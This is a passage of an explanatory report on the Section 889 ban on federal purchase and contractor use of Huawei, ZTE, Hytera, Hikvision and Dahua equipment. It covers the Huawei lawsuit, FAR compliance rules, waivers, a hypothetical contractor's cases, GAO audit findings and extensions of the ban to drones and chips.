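Huawei's best evidence that Congress intended to punish it was remarks by senators, one of whom had called for giving the company "the death penalty" by putting it out of business in the United States. Judge Mazzant found such remarks concerning but held that a few senators could not speak for Congress as a whole. The final law did not ban Huawei from the country, and it left out the House bill's findings about the company.

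Removing the penalty clause probably made the law easier to defend. Mazzant contrasted Section 889 with a New York law that had barred the utility Consolidated Edison from charging customers for the costs of a power outage. An appeals court had struck that law down, in part because it punished the company for a single past event. The penalty clause would likewise have penalized one named company for past conduct. The government could have answered that BIS, not Congress, had found ZTE's violations. Even so, ZTE would have had a better argument against the penalty clause than Huawei had against the purchasing ban.

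Mazzant also rejected the due process claim. He ruled that Congress may pass a law about a single company, and that any harm to Huawei's private contracts was a side effect of limits on the government's own contracts.

### Chip exports in the 2026 defense bill

Congress is again trying to use the defense bill to restrict American sales to China, this time of advanced AI chips. In July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export control measures to the bill. One would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months. On December 3, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the measures needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). House and Senate leaders had already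 agreed to include all three and expected to release the final text within days. In 2018, by contrast, the House bill never contained the penalty clause. The Blackwell measure would also apply to a whole class of chips, so Congress would not have to reopen a settlement that one company had already paid for.

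## Applying Section 889 and checking compliance

The purchasing ban survived Huawei's lawsuit, but it works only if officials and companies can recognize the equipment it covers. This takes more than checking for the five listed names. Whether a Hikvision camera is banned can depend on which building it is in, and a company can break the rules by using a device unrelated to its federal work.

Agencies apply the ban through the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing. According to the government's *Section 889 Policies*, the first FAR rule on Part A came out on August 13, 2019, the day Part A took effect. The first rule on Part B came out on July 14, 2020, so contractors had 30 days before the ban on using the equipment began.

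### Working out whether the ban applies

Contracting officers, who sign contracts for agencies, and companies bidding for those contracts can apply Section 889 by asking, in order, whether an item is covered equipment, whether a larger system depends on it, which of the law's bans applies, and whether an exception or waiver lifts that ban.

Section 889 covers all telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. It covers equipment from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua only when the equipment serves one of the public safety or security purposes listed in the law. The definition in *FAR Overhaul*, the government's rewrite of this part of its procurement rules, also includes the five companies' subsidiaries and affiliates, services that use covered equipment, and any company the secretary of defense adds.

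The purpose limit is open to dispute because the last item on the list, "other national security purposes", has no clear boundary. Some officials may also overlook the limit. *Telecommunications* (2026), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office, omits it from its summary of the law. A contractor that relies on the limit should therefore record why its cameras fall outside the listed purposes.

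Covered equipment breaks the rules only if it is a "substantial or essential component" of a system, or critical technology within one. The contract clauses in the Department of Energy's *Part 40* (2026) define such a component as anything necessary for the equipment, system or service to work properly. A Huawei modem would therefore count, whatever its price or size, if an alarm system needed it to send alerts. Critical technology currently means items on certain lists, such as those for weapons and export controls.

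Part A covers what agencies buy, and Part B covers what their contractors use, even in work for private customers. Part B binds only companies that contract directly with the government, because the clause requires them to pass most of its terms on to subcontractors, but not the Part B ban. A subcontractor can keep covered equipment in its own offices, but it cannot supply that equipment for the federal contract. A separate rule, in force since August 2020, limits what recipients can buy with federal grant or loan money.

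Companies selling to the Defense Department also have to check the department's own supplement to the FAR. *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (Tenaglia, 2026) sets out a section that applies Part A together with a restriction from the previous year's defense law.

### Exceptions and waivers

Section 889 kept the Senate's exemptions for services such as phone roaming and for equipment that can neither route user data nor reveal it. The regulation's rewritten clause describes that equipment less carefully, as equipment that "cannot route or redirect user data traffic or cannot permit visibility" into it. Because of the second "cannot", the clause, read literally, would exempt a device that can reveal user data but not route it. A contractor would be unwise to rely on that reading, since a regulation cannot override the statute.

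Agency heads can no longer waive the bans. A waiver could last no more than two years after a ban's effective date, regardless of when the agency granted it. Waivers of Part A therefore had to end by August 13, 2021, the date GAO also gives. Part B took effect on August 13, 2020, so waivers of it had to end by August 13, 2022.

The director of national intelligence can still grant waivers in the interest of national security. The Justice Department has such waivers for cell phones it uses in countries where only covered devices work on the local networks. Justice officials told GAO that agents may not connect these phones to the department's networks and should avoid discussing sensitive operations on them.

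A contracting officer who learns that a bidder has covered equipment can seek a waiver or choose another bidder. An officer who seeks a waiver cannot award the contract until written approval arrives, which gives the agency a practical reason to prefer a competitor.

### One contractor and three cases

A hypothetical company, Larkfield, sells scheduling software to the Department of Energy. Its second office, which makes apps for restaurants and does no federal work, has a Hikvision camera over the front door.

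Part B covers the whole company, so it does not matter that Larkfield's second office does no federal work. The camera is essential to that office's security system. But it is probably not covered, because watching the door of a restaurant-app business is not public safety, the protection of a government building or any of the other listed purposes. The answer would change if Larkfield used the camera to guard a power station. Many companies in this position would sensibly replace the camera anyway, since a new one costs far less than a dispute over a federal contract.

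Larkfield's employees also use phones from an American carrier. When they travel abroad, the carrier connects them to a foreign partner whose network contains Huawei equipment. The rewritten clause expressly lets contractors use services that connect to a third party's facilities, including roaming, so Larkfield can keep its phone plan. It would have a problem if the American carrier's own network depended on Huawei equipment. An employee who bought a local plan directly from the foreign company could cause the same problem, because that service would not be roaming.

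Part A is the relevant rule for the software because Larkfield sells it to an agency. If Energy installs the program on its own computers, the product contains no telecommunications equipment and the ban does not apply. If Larkfield instead runs the program as an online service from a data center that needs ZTE switches, Energy would be buying a service that depends on covered equipment, which Part A prohibits. Larkfield would also violate Part B by using the switches itself.

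### What contractors must report

The reporting rules are changing because the government is rewriting the whole Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). It has let agencies use new model text before the formal rules are final. The Energy Department's clauses date from September 2025. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, has adopted them too.

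Under the new text, submitting an offer counts as a company's representation, or formal statement, that it will not supply covered equipment under the contract and does not use such equipment itself. A company that cannot truthfully make this statement must disclose the product's brand, model and maker, what the product does and how that affects the risk, and whether a lawful alternative exists.

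The company must first make a "reasonable inquiry," which means reviewing information it already has. It does not need an internal or outside audit. This standard makes compliance affordable for small businesses, but a company has less to review if it knows little about its equipment. If Larkfield never asked who made the switches in its data center, it could honestly report that it found nothing.

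Contractors must also report problems that come up later. The clause allows 72 hours, including weekends, so if Larkfield discovers on a Friday afternoon that its service runs on ZTE switches, or a subcontractor tells it so, it must report this by Monday afternoon. Defense contractors report through a department website, and others write to their contracting officer. If Larkfield later learns more of the required information, it has another 72 hours to report it.

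The FAR Council, made up of the White House procurement office, the Defense Department, GSA and NASA, proposed a permanent version on June 23, 2026. LexBlog's *Proposed FAR Part 40 Rule* (2026) explains that the proposal would extend the reasonable inquiry from the Part B rules to other supply chain bans and apply the 72-hour deadline to all of them. Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* describes a second package of proposals in September and a last one still to come.

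### The dispute over what counts as use

Part B has been harder to apply than Part A because "use" can describe many things. A company might repair a customer's Huawei router, test equipment that contains ZTE parts, or employ someone who brings a ZTE phone to work. If "use" is read broadly, the company could lose its federal contracts for any of these, even though none would put the equipment into a government system.

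Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework for Security and Supply Chain* (2026) reports that the FAR Council's June proposal would narrow the meaning of "use" in response to comments on the original Section 889 rules. Commercial sales, maintenance, testing, warranty services and an employee's personal equipment would not, taken individually, count as use. The council also described the common inquiry standard and reporting deadline as ways to reduce the burden, and it asked for comments on the paperwork in a separate *Federal Register* notice (2026).

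The proposal keeps Part B's wide reach. A contractor would still have to check offices that do no federal work, and most of the effort would fall on companies that turn out to have no covered equipment. The proposal would also broaden some definitions. Equipment would count as produced by a banned company if that company designed or developed it, or licensed the intellectual property. Larkfield would need to know whose designs are in a device as well as who built it. Critical technology would mean any technology a system needs to operate adequately, whether or not it appears on an export control list.

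The change to representations could make checking harder for the government. Until now, contractors have also stated in the System for Award Management (SAM), a government database that purchasing officials can search, whether they use covered equipment. Under the proposal, they would make that statement with each offer instead. Officials at GSA and the Defense Department worried that employees who buy with government charge cards would lose access to current information about sellers, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Compliance System That Runs on Trust* (2026).

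### What agencies found on their networks

GAO published its first 2026 audit of Section 889 in May. It covered the six large departments with offices in the intelligence community: Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and Treasury. GAO asked each department to run a new search for covered equipment on one day between September and December 2025, then reviewed screenshots of the search settings and results.

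Four of the departments found no such devices on their networks. Energy found one possible device, which may have been a false match. Defense found three, blocked outside access to them and began removing them. Section 889 bans new purchases but lets agencies keep equipment they bought before the ban, so finding a device on a network does not prove that anyone broke the law.

These numbers are reassuring but probably too low. The Defense scan covered only the outer edge of the department's network. Scans can also miss classified networks and phones that connect only intermittently, and they cannot find cameras that are not connected. Defense, Justice and Treasury told GAO that they had some covered equipment that was not on their networks. Treasury was replacing its equipment, a set of analog cameras in one building.

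GAO also asked the departments to search only for the five named companies, because no complete public list of their subsidiaries and affiliates exists. In an earlier search, in 2019, Defense counted more than 300 networked cameras and recorders from any of the five. The total rose to about 1,500 when it included affiliates on its own list and companies that had disclosed selling covered products. The gap could be very different for routers or at another department, but a search for the five names alone cannot show that a department has no covered equipment.

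The 2019 count was incomplete, since only 17 of Defense's 46 components took part, although officials estimated that these controlled more than 75 percent of the relevant space. The count also led to little action at first. The department rated over 40 percent of the networked equipment from the five companies as high risk because it was in secure spaces, but talks in 2021 ended without agreement on what to do. By August 2025, officials did not know whether more than 1,000 other cameras and recorders, which had never been on the main network, were still in use. One official thought Defense had replaced most of them, since outdoor cameras last about five years.

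Sellers can also hide who made a product, so a buyer who relies on the label or the seller's word can miss covered equipment. Aventura Technologies, a New York company, sold Chinese-made surveillance equipment as its own. Treasury learned through an investigation of the company that Treasury buildings had cameras covered by Section 889. Aventura pleaded guilty in March 2024 to conspiring to commit fraud.

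### Spending fell, but officials seldom check the answers

The second audit, GAO's *Telecommunications*, came out on September 22 and examined how GSA and the Defense Department apply the law. It found that federal spending with the five companies fell after the ban took effect and was zero in three of the fiscal years through 2025. Waivers could explain some of the purchases after 2019. As of March 2026, nearly 90 percent of companies with active contracts in fiscal year 2025 had publicly stated that they did not use the equipment.

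The spending figures are good evidence that agencies stopped buying directly from the five companies, but weaker evidence about what agencies buy from other sellers. A payment to an American reseller for a relabeled Dahua camera, for example, would not appear as spending with Dahua. State Department officials told GAO in the May audit that equipment they had bought from resellers before the ban could contain covered parts, because resellers did not have to disclose those parts at the time.

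The 90 percent figure is based on contractors' own answers. Bureaucracy Times, quoting the audit, reported that contracting officers at GSA and Defense do not "regularly check the accuracy of representations". Their policies let them accept a contractor's answer unless something else raises a concern. This is a reasonable way to handle a huge number of contracts, and a company that lies risks a fraud case like Aventura's. But it does little to catch a company that is mistaken about its suppliers. The remaining tenth of contractors are not necessarily using banned equipment, since some may have no public answer on file.

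Better information about affiliates would help with honest mistakes. According to Bureaucracy Times, GSA had used commercial tools that trace supply chains to identify about 700 affiliates but had not given the list to other agencies. It exchanged names with the Defense Department only occasionally until GAO began the audit. Defense keeps no such list, and its officials said corporate structures change too quickly for one to stay useful. Those changes are a reason to update a list often, and having a list helped the department's own 2019 search.

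Publishing all 700 names at once could expose companies with no real tie to the five, because the same kind of tools were only 60 to 70 percent accurate when the Air Force tested them. GSA could share the list with other agencies right away and check each name before adding it to SAM, where the FAR already calls for recording known affiliates.

GAO recommended that both agencies regularly share what they know about affiliates and what they have learned from applying the ban. It listed all four of its recommendations, two for each agency, as still open.

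### Whether the ban made the government safer

Neither audit measured how much spying the ban prevented, but some benefit is plausible. In August 2024 the federal cybersecurity agency warned that attackers had exploited serious flaws in cameras from a company linked to China. An agency that no longer has such cameras on its network can't be attacked through them. GSA also automatically removes banned products from the contract catalog that other agencies buy from, which prevents some purchases.

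But Chinese hackers can also break in without using covered equipment. GAO notes that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, has broken into American telecommunications, energy, water and transportation systems since at least 2021, two years after agencies had to stop buying covered equipment. GAO does not attribute those break-ins to equipment from the five companies. No purchasing rule could end Chinese hacking, and the break-ins do not show whether the ban reduced it. Finding out would require comparing break-ins at agencies that removed the equipment early with those at agencies that kept it, which neither audit tried to do.

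### Using the same method for drones and chips

Congress has since used purchasing bans against other products, and the contract clause that enforces Section 889 now also covers TikTok and drones from certain foreign makers. The drone ban avoids part of the problem with affiliates because a federal council lists the banned makers in SAM, and contractors must search that list before offering or using a drone.

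A ban on certain Chinese magnets and metals takes effect in January 2027, and one on Chinese semiconductors follows that December, according to Bureaucracy Times. Banned chips will probably be harder to detect than banned cameras, because a camera usually carries a brand name, though sometimes a false one, while a chip sits inside a product that many suppliers may have helped build.

The government has limited knowledge of those suppliers. The Defense Department alone relies on more than 200,000, and GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (2025) found that the department had learned little about the vast majority of them despite its efforts. GSA plans to use customs records more to trace where goods come from, which could help with imported products. But if agencies enforce the chip ban through the same reasonable inquiry, a contractor that has never asked its suppliers whose chips they use will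 have almost nothing to check.
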